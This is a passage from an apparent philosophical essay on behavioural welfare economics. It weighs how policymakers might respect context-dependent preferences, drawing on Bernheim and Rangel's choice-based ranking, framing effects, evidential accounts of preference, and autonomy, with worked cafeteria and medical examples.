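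Fumagalli cites experiments in which people tended to revise circular preferences once they noticed them, which is some evidence that people accept coherence as a standard. But there is usually more than one way to become coherent. Joe could also remove the conflict with a single change by giving up his intention to stay healthy. That intention probably supports much else in his life, such as his morning runs, so giving it up would create new conflicts. For the student with two valuations of the mug, though, lowering one seems no more drastic than raising the other. We might break such ties with outside knowledge, such as the fact that health is usually good for people. Hausman can do that because he treats preferences as one source of evidence among several. Someone who thinks that satisfying a person's preferences is itself what makes that person better off has no further facts about their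 welfare to appeal to.

A more demanding proposal relies on something already stable in Joe. DesRoches (2020), in *Value Commitment, Resolute Choice, and the Normative Foundations of Behavioural Welfare Economics*, supposes that Joe is committed to his health. He has a lasting attachment to it, believes he has good reasons for this, and still endorses it when he reflects. At every moment, he would rather have a hundred lunches with fruit than a hundred with cake. But at each lunch, he would most like cake today and fruit on the other days. If he acts on that wish every time, he ends up with a hundred slices of cake, which he never wanted. A resolute Joe adopts a plan that suits his commitment and sticks to it. If he abandons the plan for no good reason, he makes a mistake by his own standards.

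This gives a policymaker something real to respect, and it answers part of the story about the mirror, because Joe still has his commitment when he enters the cafeteria. But it seldom determines what he should eat on a particular day. DesRoches allows that a healthy plan can include some cake, that Joe may reconsider his commitment, and that a wish may be strong enough to justify an exception. The test for an exception is whether Joe would be willing to give in to every wish that strong. A cafeteria director who sees him reach for the cake can't tell whether he is following his plan.

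DesRoches also admits that the account covers only people with such commitments, mainly those who recognise that they have a problem with self-control. The number of such people is disputed. Sunstein asked about 200 people online whether they had any problem with self-control, and 70% agreed, though only 15% did so strongly. Sugden replies that this is a very weak test, and that opening the question with "Many people believe" was itself a nudge. He would rather count the people who choose to restrain themselves. At a British betting firm with 2.7 million online users, a button that let gamblers lock themselves out led to about 3,000 locked accounts a week. That is roughly 0.1% of users, although over a year it could come to nearly 6% if nobody used the button twice. Even when people do have commitments to health or thrift, these can't be used to work out what a coffee mug is worth.

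### Whose preferences are they?

Thoma turns these difficulties into a dilemma about what purified preferences are. They may be real mental states that people fail to act on, or hypothetical preferences that people would have in better circumstances.

If the preferences people would have without error are real, anyone whose choices depend on context is acting against her own better judgement at least some of the time. That may be true of a smoker who longs to quit, but it is implausible of people who make Allais's combination of choices, many of whom see nothing wrong with it. *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* makes the related objection that Thaler and Sunstein's standard is inconsistent with the finding that people construct preferences when they have to choose.

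If purified preferences are hypothetical, they need not exist in Joe's mind, but then it is unclear why they should count as his. Thoma imagines knowing everything in every publicly available source. She might then always prefer doing something else to reading or learning more, but that would not mean she has no interest in reading now.

Fumagalli has a good answer to this example. On his view, what matters is what an informed version of Thoma would want for the actual Thoma, not what she would want for herself. An informed Thoma with nothing left to read could still want her ignorant counterpart to have a good library. But the answer works only if the informed Thoma still cares about the actual Thoma's interests and outlook. Fumagalli quotes the philosopher Don Loeb, who argues that a fully informed counterpart might be so different from the original person that it is hard to see why its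 wishes should matter to that person's good. Connie Rosati similarly doubts that an actual person would recognise such a counterpart's judgements as authoritative.

Fumagalli thinks that these objections defeat only ideal preferences, since informed preferences stay much closer to the person. They do stay closer, but they may not settle on one value. If we told the student with the mug everything there is to know about mugs, she would still be recognisably herself, but she would probably still have two valuations. We might have to change her a good deal more to get down to one. Fumagalli accepts that the result may be a range, such as $3.12 to $7.12, and thinks that a range can still be useful, but the formula would then no longer have a single *V*.

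Fumagalli's main argument for preferring informed and consistent preferences also helps his theory less than it seems to. He says that satisfying them tends to bring people higher payoffs that matter to their welfare. For example, someone with circular preferences may accept a series of trades that is sure to lose her money. But we need a way to measure those payoffs. If we measure them independently of her preferences, her preferences seem to be a guide to her welfare, not what it consists of. If we measure them by her informed preferences, it is no surprise that satisfying those preferences scores well. Fumagalli could reply that a sure loss frustrates her own wish for more money, and this seems right. But the reply works because that wish is stable, and it doesn't help us decide which of two context-dependent preferences to satisfy.

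Thoma's own solution starts from people's desires about taste, health and cost, and treats a preference as mistaken only when it serves those desires badly. This keeps purified preferences connected to what the person wants but leaves many of them indeterminate.

### The patient and the two frames

Sunstein and Sugden disagree about a case with much higher stakes than lunch. Thomas has a serious illness and is unsure whether to have an operation that has both benefits and risks. His doctor advises him to have it, stressing how much he has to lose if he doesn't, and he agrees. In a parallel world, the doctor advises against it, stressing how much he has to lose if he does, and Thomas again agrees. Sunstein says that Thomas will be happy with the decision in either world. So he is better off, by his own judgement, with the operation in one world and without it in the other.

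Sunstein accepts that the doctor can't use Thomas's judgement to decide which advice to give. He concludes that "there is no escaping at least some kind of welfarist analysis", by which he means asking directly what would be good for Thomas. He still thinks we can use people's own judgements to rule out some nudges. For example, if an employer puts the salads in front and a customer, Gretchen, starts eating them but turns out not to like salad, the nudge fails the test.

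Sugden argues that there is a deeper problem, because Sunstein assumes that Thomas will keep the judgement he formed under the doctor's frame. If Thomas looks at a medical website that uses the opposite frame shortly before the operation, he may wish he had refused. His preferences depend on the frame rather than being settled, and he happened to be in one frame when he chose. A judgement that changes with the frame can't be used to decide between frames. Sugden concludes that Thaler and Sunstein need purified preferences after all, with all the problems they bring.

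Thomas might stick with his decision, as some patients would, or change his mind with every article he reads, as others would. Either way, the doctor can't use Thomas's judgement to choose what to advise. If it settles, Thomas will approve of whichever advice he received, and if it doesn't, he will approve of each in turn. The doctor could get an answer by inquiring directly into welfare, as Sunstein proposes, but that answer would no longer rest on Thomas's own judgement of which outcome is better.

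### The order of reflection

The doctor might try to avoid this by showing Thomas both frames and giving him time to think. That would be an improvement, and it is close to what Fumagalli means by an informed preference. But Thomas still has to read about the operation in some order. If he reads about the risks first, he may see the benefits as compensation for them, and if he reads about the benefits first, he may see the risks as something he must accept to get them. He could reach different conclusions depending on the order, even though he would be fully informed either way.

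Infante and colleagues discuss a record of such reflection by the statistician Leonard Savage, one of the founders of expected utility theory. When Savage first saw Allais's gambles, he made the combination of choices that violates the theory. He then imagined a lottery with a hundred tickets and assigned the prizes so that, in each situation, the two gambles differed only if one of the first eleven tickets came up. He asked himself whether he would give up $500,000 for a ten-to-one chance of $2,500,000, and decided he would not. So he kept his choice of the certain $500,000 in the first situation and reversed his choice in the second, feeling that he had "corrected an error".

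Savage's final preferences satisfied his axioms, but he could have reached different ones that also did, without making a mistake of logic. Suppose he had begun with the second situation and felt sure that a 10% chance of the larger prize was better than an 11% chance of the smaller one. He could have kept that preference and revised his choice of the certain $500,000 instead. Infante and colleagues write that there seems no reason to suppose that his "particular sequence of reflections" leads to the one correct answer. This is a single case, so it does not show how often people's conclusions depend on where they start.

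The problem is likely to be worse when people compare whole ways of life. To be fully informed about living in a village and in a city, someone would need to know what it is like to live in each. If she lives in the city first, the village may seem dull, and if she starts in the village, the city may seem unbearable. Perhaps an ideal adviser could forget one life before trying the other, but she would then have to compare them from memory, in some order and mood. The philosopher David Sobel, whom Fumagalli also quotes, calls it misguided to hope to assess welfare from a fully informed vantage point.

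A defender of purified preferences could count a ranking only if the person would reach it in every reasonable order of reflection. The customer with the nut allergy would reject the almond cake whether she learned about the almonds before or after hearing how good it tasted, and Luke would want his medicine however his doctor raised the subject. On this test, Thomas might have no purified preference about his operation, and the student might have none between the mug and five dollars.

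## Respecting only the choices that hold in every setting

To find a preference that holds under every order of reflection, an adviser has to imagine how the person would reflect. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, apply a similar test to what people actually choose. They rank option A above option B for a person if, in every context that counts, she never chooses B when she could have A. If her choices between the two vary, they leave the pair unranked.

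They distinguish two ways of understanding traditional welfare economics. In the first, a choice matters because it reveals what the person is trying to achieve. They adopt the second, in which choices guide us "because they are choices, not because they reflect something else". So they don't have to decide whether a cafeteria customer who takes whatever is in front has a hidden ranking of cake and fruit.

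### From a record of choices to a partial ranking

An analyst first records what a person chooses from each menu and under what conditions. Bernheim and Rangel call a condition "ancillary" if it may affect her choice but is irrelevant to how someone else should evaluate the options for her. Examples are which option is the default, when she chooses, and what number she has just seen. These are contexts in the sense used so far, but Bernheim and Rangel suggest identifying them differently, by imagining that somebody else makes the decision for her. A red car is red whoever picks it, so its colour belongs to the option. Having just seen a random number is a fact about her as the chooser that no longer applies when somebody else chooses, so it belongs to the context. They accept that some cases are less clear and that analysts may classify them differently.

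The analyst then discards any choice that she can show to be a mistake, and uses the rest to construct a ranking called P∗. Let *C*(*X*, *d*) be what the person is willing to choose from menu *X* in context *d*. Then

*x* P∗ *y* if and only if, for every remaining menu *X* that contains both options and every context *d*, *y* is not in *C*(*X*, *d*).

In words, she never takes *y* when she could have had *x*.

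Suppose a cafeteria offers a customer two snacks at a time from cake, fruit and oatcakes. One layout puts the cake in front, and another puts the fruit in front. When offered cake and fruit, she takes whichever is in front, but she takes either of them over oatcakes in both layouts. If we count only the choices that hold in both layouts, cake and fruit both rank above oatcakes, and neither ranks above the other.

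Now the cafeteria adds an order form for people who eat at their desks. On the form, she picks cake over fruit and cake over oatcakes, but she also picks oatcakes over fruit. That last choice removes the ranking of fruit above oatcakes. A new context can remove rankings of these snacks but never add any, because P∗ requires every context to agree. For the same reason, discarding a choice can restore a ranking. If the analyst learns that she took "oatcakes" to mean small sweet cakes, although the form described them as savoury biscuits, the analyst can discard her choice of oatcakes over fruit, and fruit ranks above oatcakes again.

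| Pair on offer | Her choice with cake in front | With fruit in front | On the order form | Ranked higher, using the two layouts | Using all three contexts | After discarding the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cake or fruit | Cake | Fruit | Cake | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| Cake or oatcakes | Cake | Cake | Cake | Cake | Cake | Cake |
| Fruit or oatcakes | Fruit | Fruit | Oatcakes | Fruit | Neither | Fruit |

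Cake and fruit stay unranked even though the customer took the cake in two contexts out of three. Bernheim and Rangel see two problems with following the majority. An analyst could create any number of contexts by making small changes to the order form, and the customer might best understand what she is getting in the rarest context. Asking her which context she trusts doesn't help much. Her answer would be another choice made in some context, and we would need a reason to let it override the others.

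In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2016), Bernheim proves that P∗ is the only ranking that meets three requirements. It must contain no cycles. It must rank *x* above *y* if the person never chooses *y* when *x* is available. And if she chooses an option in a context that counts, it must not rank anything else on that menu above her choice.

Any ranking that meets the requirements must include every comparison in P∗, since those are exactly the cases in which she never chooses the lower option when the higher one is on the menu. It can't include any others, because it would then place *x* above *y* even though she had taken *y* with *x* on the menu. P∗ also can't contain a cycle. If cake ranked above fruit, fruit above oatcakes and oatcakes above cake, she could never take any of the three from a menu of all three, yet she has to take one. The proof is sound, but the requirement never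 to rank anything above what she chose already amounts to requiring unanimity, so anyone who would rather follow a large majority of her choices will reject it.

### What counts as a mistake

To discard choices because they conflict with a person's true preferences, analysts would already need to know those preferences. Bernheim proposes a test that avoids this circularity. He counts a choice as a mistake if the person understood her options or their consequences in a way that conflicts with the information available to her, which he calls characterisation failure, and if she would choose another option on the same menu in a setting where she did not misunderstand.

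In his example, Norma chooses between a red box of apples and a yellow box of pears. She has looked inside both, but she misremembers and takes the yellow box because she thinks it holds bananas. This is a characterisation failure, but it may not be a mistake, since she may also like pears more than apples. It is a mistake if she would take the red box after a second look. Similarly, the customer's misunderstanding affected both of her order-form choices involving oatcakes, but only choosing oatcakes over fruit was a mistake, because she also takes cake over oatcakes at the counter.

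Regret does not prove that someone made a mistake. If Norma opens the yellow box and wishes she had picked the apples, she may just have changed her mind. But if she adds that she had forgotten about the pears, we know what she misunderstood.

Inconsistent choices don't prove a mistake either. Suppose a man will pay less for a $10 investment that grows by 6% a day for 15 days than for a promise of $24 in 15 days, though both pay almost exactly the same amount. He may be unable to work out compound interest, or the two descriptions may bring different considerations to mind. Bernheim would test his understanding of compound interest, and would discard the price he offered for the investment only if he failed the test.

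Researchers don't always meet this standard. Raj Chetty, Adam Looney and Kory Kroft found that shoppers bought less when the displayed prices included sales tax than when shops added it at the till. They treated the purchases made without tax on the label as mistakes, but their survey found that shoppers knew about the taxes. Shoppers may not have thought about the tax while choosing, but Bernheim points out that the researchers assumed this without showing it. Seeing the tax on the label might instead have made people think harder about where their money was going.

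By this test, the people in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment who picked two gambles that together made a worse one probably made a mistake. They had all the information they needed to combine the gambles, and a few questions could establish whether they had done so. The hungry office worker who orders a chocolate bar for next week is different, because she knows what a chocolate bar is. Unless she has misjudged how hungry she will be, her choice stays in the record, along with the apple she would have ordered after lunch, and the two snacks are unranked.

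### Why count only choices that never vary?

Robert Sugden objects to this approach in his 2018 book, *The Community of Advantage*. As Thoma reports, he points out that Bernheim and Rangel rank options only where choices, once corrected for mistakes, are the same in every context, without assuming that everyone has context-independent preferences. She takes him to be asking why the measure of people's welfare shouldn't depend on context if their choices do. Bernheim's proof doesn't settle this question, because it assumes that there is one ranking for all contexts.

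Thoma thinks the objection succeeds against one reading of the method, on which we should respect people's true preferences and unambiguous choices reveal what those are. We would then have to explain why only unambiguous choices reveal true preferences. The natural explanation is that only these choices come from an inner rational agent, which brings back the problems of purification.

Her answer is that we should defer instead to the desires about taste, cost and health from which people form their preferences. Unless we have clear evidence of a mistake, we should presume that a person weighs these desires in a permissible way each time they choose. If someone always takes cake over oatcakes, cake serves their desires better on every permissible weighing we have seen. If they sometimes take cake over fruit and sometimes fruit over cake, we have seen permissible weighings that favour each.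 The two cases differ in how far the person's desires settle the choice, so we don't have to call it irrational to switch between cake and fruit.

A pair of options might remain open on this account for two reasons. The person's desires may be too imprecise to rank the options, or they may rank them in a way we lack the evidence to discover. Thoma holds that someone who opposes paternalism should treat both cases alike, since it is better to leave a comparison open than to override a choice on weak evidence.

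This is a good answer to Sugden, but it changes what we are respecting. In the original paper, choices counted because they were choices, whereas for Thoma they count as evidence of how well an option serves a person's desires, and that evidence can be misleading. The woman comparing two flats chose the lighter one, flat A, both on a sunny afternoon and at her desk, so P∗ places it above flat B. But after a late train home, she might have cared enough about living near work to choose flat B. If that weighing is also permissible, her desires never settled which flat was better, and we failed to observe the context that would have shown this. We can be surer when one option is better in every way she cares about, but then we could have ranked the options from her desires without observing her choices.

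If choices are evidence, it is also unclear why one exception should cancel all the rest. A customer who takes the fruit in 99 layouts and the cake in one has given us some reason to think that fruit serves her desires better. Contexts are hard to count, so we can't simply go with the majority, but her choices are still evidence. Thoma could reply that it is more cautious to leave the two options unranked. That is persuasive when the alternative is to take the cake off someone's tray, but less so when a director has to choose some layout anyway.

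Thoma also worries that her own account lets other people correct a person's choice of means, for example by handing Norma the red box. She asks why, if we respect people's judgements even when they are wrong about what is good for them, we shouldn't also respect their judgements when they are wrong about how to get what they want. Anyone who defers to people out of respect for their autonomy will find that hard to answer.

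### When each person answers only once

An analyst can apply Bernheim and Rangel's definition directly only if she knows, or can predict, what the same person would choose in different contexts. Many experiments show each person a single version of the question. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, work out what such data can show about a group. They make four assumptions:

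- The frame does not change which option a person prefers.
- The people who see each frame are alike, as they would be if the researchers assigned frames at random.
- Anyone who would choose the same option in both frames prefers that option.
- If the frame affects people's choices, it pushes them all in the same direction.

In the disease problem, 72% chose the sure programme under the "saved" wording and 22% under the "die" wording. Suppose that the "saved" wording only ever pushes people towards the sure programme. Then anyone who chose it under the "die" wording would also have chosen it under the other, so 22% choose it in both frames. By the same reasoning, the 28% who took the gamble despite the "saved" wording would take it in both. The other 50% switch. Among consistent choosers, the share who prefer the sure programme is therefore

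0.22 / (0.22 + 0.28) = 0.44, or 44%.

So a small majority of the consistent choosers prefer the gamble, although most people who read the "saved" version picked the sure programme.

The 44% figure assumes that nobody switches the opposite way, choosing the gamble when lives are "saved" and the sure programme when people "die". If a share *s* of people do, the calculation wrongly counts them as consistent twice, once in the 22% and once in the 28%. The correct figure is then (0.22 − *s*) / (0.50 − 2*s*), which is 40% when *s* is 0.10 and zero when *s* is 0.22, so without that assumption 44% is only an upper limit.

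Even with the assumption, we cannot tell from the data what the switchers prefer. Overall support for the sure programme is 22% if none of them prefer it and 72% if all of them do. It has a majority only if more than 56% of them prefer it. If some people may switch the opposite way, the range of possible support widens to between 0% and 94%.

Goldin and Reck explain why the switchers may have different preferences from everyone else. Education or experience could make people less sensitive to wording and also affect what they want. People may also think harder when they have more at stake, and those with the most at stake may tend to favour one of the options. In the pension data that Goldin and Reck analyse, employees who were more sensitive to the default were also more likely to prefer joining the plan.

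One of their remedies is to compare people who are similar in ways that researchers can observe. Suppose that half of the students in the disease experiment had studied statistics. Of these, 40% choose the sure programme in both frames, 40% choose the gamble in both and 20% switch. In the other half, the figures are 4%, 16% and 80%. The averages across all students are still 22%, 28% and 50%. Among the consistent choosers, 50% of those in the statistics group and 20% of those in the other group choose the sure programme. If the switchers in each group have the same preferences as its consistent choosers, overall support for the sure programme is 35%, not 44%.

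Such an estimate makes sense only if the switchers prefer one of the programmes. Goldin and Reck note that anyone who thinks inconsistent choosers have no preference worth counting should limit the analysis to the consistent ones. On Thoma's account, many of the switchers may have desires that don't settle which programme is better, and the 35% figure would then reflect preferences they don't have.

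The preferences of the consistent choosers are also open to doubt. Goldin and Reck point out that if a bias affects people equally in every frame, they will make the same mistake every time. P∗ has the same weakness, because a mistake that a person makes in every context counts as an unambiguous choice unless someone finds evidence of a misunderstanding.

### The pairs left unranked

A partial ranking can still be useful. The student's valuation of the mug runs from $3.12 to $7.12, depending on the frame. On Bernheim's approach, a scheme that gave her the mug and charged her $2 would make her better off, and one that charged her $8 would make her worse off. The answer would be unclear only for prices inside the range.

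Uncertainty about what people prefer sometimes hardly affects which policy is best. Bernheim describes a study he and two colleagues did of default contributions to American workplace pensions. Employees stick to the default so often that they seem to find opting out very burdensome. Analysts disagree about whether to count this apparent burden in full or to treat it mostly as a product of procrastination or inattention. But only the people who opt out bear it, and for them it tends to be small. The researchers therefore reached similar conclusions about the best default whichever way they counted, and did not have to decide which context revealed what employees really wanted.

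In other cases, the method gives no ranking where someone needs one. A cafeteria director's layout affects only the customers whose choice between cake and fruit depends on it, and the method doesn't rank the two for those customers. Goldin and Reck make the same complaint, that the approach gives no information about the people whose behaviour the frame shapes. Thomas's doctor has the same problem, because both of Thomas's decisions about the operation stay in the record unless one of them rests on a misunderstanding.

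The problem grows with the number of contexts. Bernheim and Rangel concede that if analysts counted every conceivable context, inconsistencies might be so common that choices would be almost useless as a guide. They suggest excluding situations that confuse or manipulate people. Confusion fits the test for a mistake well enough, but manipulation may not, since a customer who buys a cake because of a clever display may know exactly what she is buying and what it will do to her. If the analyst counts that choice, the seller can remove one of her rankings from the analysis by finding one display that reverses it. Excluding it requires a judgement about which influences are acceptable, which the analyst can't get from the customer's choices.

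Bernheim replies that a missing ranking reflects the limits of what we know, so the honest response is to admit it and look for more evidence of mistakes. That is the right advice when one of the choices was a mistake that nobody has uncovered yet. But if a customer understands both snacks perfectly and her desires don't settle which is better, there is nothing more to uncover. The director still has to put something at the front of the counter and will need some other reason for choosing it.

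## Respecting choices as evidence of what is good for the chooser

The director could decide what to put in front by asking what is good for her customers, treating their choices as one piece of evidence. Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, defend economists' use of preferences in this way. Cost-benefit analysts measure how much a policy helps people by how much those people would pay for it. On the evidential account, this requires only that preferences be reliable signs of what is good for people, not that well-being consist in getting what one prefers. Hausman and McPherson think preferences are reliable signs when people are concerned with their own interests and are reasonably good judges of what will serve them.

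The account is compatible with most theories of well-being. *Endogenous preferences, environmental economics, and welfare* (2026) supports it with an argument from the philosopher Richard Kraut, who denies that anything is good for a person simply because he wants it. If a miracle removed someone's wish for health and changed nothing else, health would still be good for him. The argument is less convincing for personal projects, since finishing a novel may not benefit someone much if he no longer cares about it. But even someone who thinks well-being consists in satisfying purified preferences can treat actual choices as evidence of those preferences.

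Hersch (2015), in *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*, divides Hausman's conditions into three. The chooser must have true beliefs about her options, be competent to judge which would benefit her, and be aiming at her own benefit. The customer with the nut allergy lacked a true belief about the cake. A mildly hungry person who gives her sandwich to a famished stranger may meet the first two conditions, but her choice is little evidence of what is good for her, because she isn't aiming at her own benefit.

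To check whether someone judges competently, we already need some idea of what is good for her. Hausman relies on platitudes, such as that enjoyment makes people better off and illness makes them worse off. On Hersch's reading, we use platitudes to identify the kinds of situation in which people judge well, then trust their choices in similar situations where no platitude applies. Context effects make it riskier to extend that trust. The arrangement of food on a counter can affect whether people choose cake or fruit, but few people would choose an illness because of how the options were arranged, so good judgement about illness may not carry over to cake and fruit. Sarch (2015), in *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, argues that Hausman and McPherson still have to show that self-interested preferences are reliable enough, or are at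 least the best evidence we have.

A much older argument for trusting people's choices comes from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill wrote that ordinary people have, about their own lives, "means of knowledge immeasurably surpassing those that can be possessed by anyone else". Society can only apply general presumptions, which may be wrong in general or just wrong for the person concerned. Because this is a claim about who knows more, experiments showing that people choose badly do not refute it unless somebody else would choose better for them. The customer who takes whatever food is in front still knows things the director doesn't, such as whether she skipped breakfast and whether the last slice of cake gave her a headache.

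### What a reversal tells an observer

Context-dependence usually makes a choice weaker evidence, but not worthless. An example with made-up numbers shows how much difference it can make. Before the director has watched a customer choose, she thinks it equally likely that fruit is clearly better for him, that cake is clearly better, and that the two are about equally good. She also believes that he takes whichever is in front 95% of the time if it is clearly better for him, 80% if the two are about equally good, and 30% if it is clearly worse.

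By Bayes' rule, she multiplies the starting probability of each possibility by the probability that he would choose as he did if that possibility were true. She then rescales the results so they add up to 100%.

| What she sees | Fruit clearly better | Little between them | Cake clearly better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| He takes fruit when fruit is in front | 46% | 39% | 15% |
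| He takes fruit when cake is in front | 74% | 21% | 5% |
| He takes fruit in both layouts | 79% | 19% | 2% |
| He takes whatever is in front in both layouts | 24% | 53% | 24% |

Taking the fruit when it is in front is weak evidence, since he might have taken it anyway. Taking it from behind the cake is much stronger evidence, and accounts for most of her confidence after she sees him choose fruit twice.

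The reversal is informative too. If either snack is clearly better for him, the probability that he takes the front one both times is 0.95 × 0.30, or 0.285. If the two are about equally good for him, it is 0.80 × 0.80, or 0.64. The probability that they are about equally good rises from 33% to 0.64 / (0.285 + 0.64 + 0.285), or 53%. Bernheim and Rangel's method leaves the pair unranked, whereas the director now has some reason to think that a wrong guess would do the chooser little harm.

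These results depend on how strongly the layout influences the customer. If he always took whatever was in front, even when it was clearly worse for him, she would learn nothing from his choices, and every row would be 33%. Thomas's doctor may be in nearly that position, because a frightened patient might follow the doctor's framing even if one option were far better for him. His reversal therefore isn't evidence that the stakes are low. The calculation also assumes that the two choices are independent given what is good for the customer. If he takes fruit on Tuesday only because he remembers taking it on Monday, she learns less from the second choice.

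When the pull is equally strong in both directions, a reversal doesn't change how likely fruit is to be the better snack relative to cake. Suppose the director initially thought there was a 50% chance that fruit was clearly better for the customer, a 20% chance that cake was, and a 30% chance that there was little difference, perhaps because she knew that the customer had diabetes. After the reversal, these probabilities would be about 36%, 15% and 49%, and fruit would still be about two and a half times as likely as cake to be clearly better. So she can rely on what she knew beforehand and put the fruit in front. However, her initial probabilities may reflect only her own opinion of cake.

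### A presumption that can be rebutted

Sunstein proposed in 2020 that regulators should presume each person is the best judge of what will promote her own well-being, to the extent that she is adequately informed and sufficiently free of behavioural biases. In one of his examples, Sarah Masters buys a car and turns down a $75 package of safety features that includes a rear-view camera. Her refusal is weaker evidence of what is good for her if she didn't know what the camera does or was unrealistically optimistic about her driving. To find out what buyers like her would want, Sunstein would look at people who have the relevant information, choose actively instead of accepting a default, are free of such biases, and attend to every important feature of the options.

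Sunstein thinks even an informed and unbiased choice can lose its authority if it leads to a life that is bad by any reasonable standard, such as a short and painful one. He thinks regulators should be very slow to make this judgement because good lives vary so widely, but he does not rule it out. Bernheim defers more to the chooser. He would let an analyst correct Norma about which box holds the apples, but not about whether she should want apples.

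Sunstein replies that wanting apples is also a judgement about means. Norma presumably wants them because they taste good or are healthy, and she could be wrong about either. But he recognises that this reasoning can go too far. A good snack is a means to a good afternoon, which is a means to a good life. If only the wish for a good life counts as an end, a regulator who promises to correct people's means and never their ends could still override almost any choice.

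Critics of paternalism will find this alarming, all the more so because Hausman (2012), in *Why Satisfy Preferences?*, accepts that there is little reason to satisfy preferences when they are not good evidence of welfare. A director who knew better than her customers would then have little reason to let them choose. The sandwich case is also a problem for his view, because the donor's choice is poor evidence of what is good for her, yet most of us would think it wrong to take the sandwich from the stranger and give it back to her.

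The best reply to the worry about the director is Mill's, that outsiders seldom know better. Schkade and Kahneman (1998) provide some support in *Does Living in California Make People Happy?* They asked 1,993 students at two Midwestern and two Californian universities to rate satisfaction with life on a scale from −5 to +5. Some rated their own lives, and others rated the life of a similar student at another of the universities. Californians and Midwesterners were equally satisfied with their own lives, but students in both regions expected a Californian to be about 0.6 points more satisfied than a Midwesterner.

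Schkade and Kahneman call this a focusing illusion. When people judge a whole by thinking about one part of it, they give that part too much weight. Students who imagined life in the other region thought about the weather, which the people living there rarely considered when they rated their lives. In a separate survey of 119 students, those who had never known a paraplegic guessed that paraplegics were in a bad mood 43% of the time and a good mood 32% of the time. Those with a paraplegic friend or relative guessed 20% and 53%.

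Outsiders are thus prone to the same shifts of attention as choosers, and often know less. But a Midwestern student deciding whether to move to California is also imagining a life she has never led. The study supports deferring to people's judgments about the lives they have more than to their forecasts about lives they haven't tried.

Mill's reply also fails whenever an outsider has better evidence about what is good for a person. Hausman could then say that what is good for her is a separate question from what others may do to her, and that she may have a right to decide badly. This answer is reasonable and would also apply to the sandwich case, but it means that the value of choices as evidence is only part of the reason to respect them.

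### Asking people how their lives are going

If choices are uneven evidence, perhaps policymakers should measure welfare directly by asking people how satisfied they are. The California study gives some support for this approach. The researchers told half of the students that the survey was about how climate affects well-being, and this mild prompt did not seem to make them think of the weather when they rated their lives.

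A stronger prompt can have a large effect. Schkade and Kahneman describe a study in which researchers asked students how happy they were and how many dates they had had in the past month. The correlation between the answers was near zero when the happiness question came first and .66 when the dating question came first, and neither order is obviously the right one. Such large effects may be unusual, though. Replication Index, a website that examines research in psychology, cites a 2005 meta-analysis by Schimmack and Oishi in which earlier questions had only a small and inconsistent effect on life-satisfaction ratings. These ratings, like choices, are therefore imperfect but usable evidence.

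Using both kinds of evidence is harder when they conflict. Hersch argues that platitudes support life-satisfaction surveys and other measures just as they support choices, so the evidential account gives no reason to favour choices. He cites Redelmeier and Kahneman's study of colonoscopy patients. The patients' later preferences barely correlated with how long the procedure had lasted (.03), but correlated much more strongly with the average of the worst pain and the pain in the last three minutes (.67). A patient may therefore prefer a longer procedure that ends gently to a shorter one with less total pain.

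To combine the patient's preference with the minute-by-minute record of pain, as the director combined her observations, we would have to decide how much each should count. That depends on whether pain matters mainly as people feel it or as they remember it, which more data would not settle. Hersch seems right that Hausman can't avoid questions about the nature of well-being in such cases, although he can avoid them where the measures agree or one is clearly unreliable.

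*Happiness, higher wants, and policy evaluation* (2026) raises the possibility that institutions also shape the aspirations against which people judge their outcomes. For instance, a school that made its pupils more ambitious might leave them less satisfied even though their lives had improved.

### Ranges that other evidence can narrow

*Endogenous preferences, environmental economics, and welfare* deals with the same difficulty for preferences. In 2007 the city of Ljubljana announced a plan that included closing its centre to cars. Many residents protested, but approval was high once the closure took effect. Residents may have learned something, such as that the shops would stay open, or they may simply have preferred whichever arrangement they currently had. If so, we can't easily identify their true preference by asking which fits better with their other attitudes, because living with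 a car-free centre may also have changed how much they valued quiet or a quick journey to work.

The article suggests treating such a person as having one imprecise preference that covers a range. Thoma (2026) similarly observes in *The precision fallacy* that economists model people's attitudes as precise when they are often fuzzy. In the article's main example, a regulator is considering a ban on less energy-efficient models of an appliance. The efficient model has an even chance of saving its owner €1,500 or costing her €1,000. Before a ban, the buyer compares the efficient model with what she has now and counts losses double, so its value to her is 0.5 × 1,500 − 2 × 0.5 × 1,000 = −€250. After a ban, the efficient model becomes her status quo and she counts gains and losses equally, so its value is 0.5 × 1,500 − 0.5 × 1,000 = €250. She would oppose the ban beforehand and approve of it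 afterwards, without having learned anything.

Her preference therefore ranges from −€250 to €250, and the regulator can't tell from it whether the ban would benefit her. But if preferences are only evidence of welfare, the regulator can add other evidence, such as a randomised trial that measures how the appliance affects people's lives. The regulator could use an estimated benefit of €100 from the trial, because it falls within the range. If the estimate were €400, the regulator could credit the appliance with no more than €250, because the article treats the ends of the range as limits on what policymakers may conclude.

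An advertiser could widen these limits by adding a context, just as a seller could upset Bernheim and Rangel's ranking. Fixed limits are also odd in an account that treats preferences as evidence. In the cafeteria example, no choice ruled out any possibility, and strong enough evidence from elsewhere could have outweighed all of the customer's choices. The article defends the limits on other grounds, drawing on the philosophers Daniel Haybron and Valerie Tiberius, who argue that a government's policies are legitimate only if they don't impose an external standard of well-being on people. On their view, a regulator could be right that the appliance was worth €400 to the buyer and still not be entitled to act on that figure.

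## Respecting the person's right to decide

A doctor can be right about what is good for a patient and still not be entitled to act on it. *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will* (Groll, 2012) describes Bob, who has had a stroke and can't get enough nutrition to survive without a surgically placed feeding tube. Bob understands that the operation has small risks and large benefits, but he refuses it because he doesn't think it is worth the risk. Groll assumes everyone will agree that the doctor should not operate, although she may try to change Bob's mind. Bob's refusal is poor evidence of what is good for him, so if the doctor has to respect it, there must be another reason.

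One possible reason to respect Bob's choice is that his preference is autonomous, or roughly, truly his own. Another is that Bob is a competent adult deciding about his own body, so he has the authority to decide however he came by his preference. Context-dependence is a much bigger problem for the first reason than for the second.

### Preferences that are truly one's own

Valdman (2007), in *Respecting Persons, Respecting Preferences*, argues that the state should help its citizens satisfy their autonomous preferences, unless something more important conflicts with this. He argues that the state owes them this because they are persons, not for the sake of their well-being. On his view, the same feature makes a preference both autonomous and worthy of respect. Unlike money, which someone can come to own by accident through a bequest, a preference is hers only if she makes it her own.

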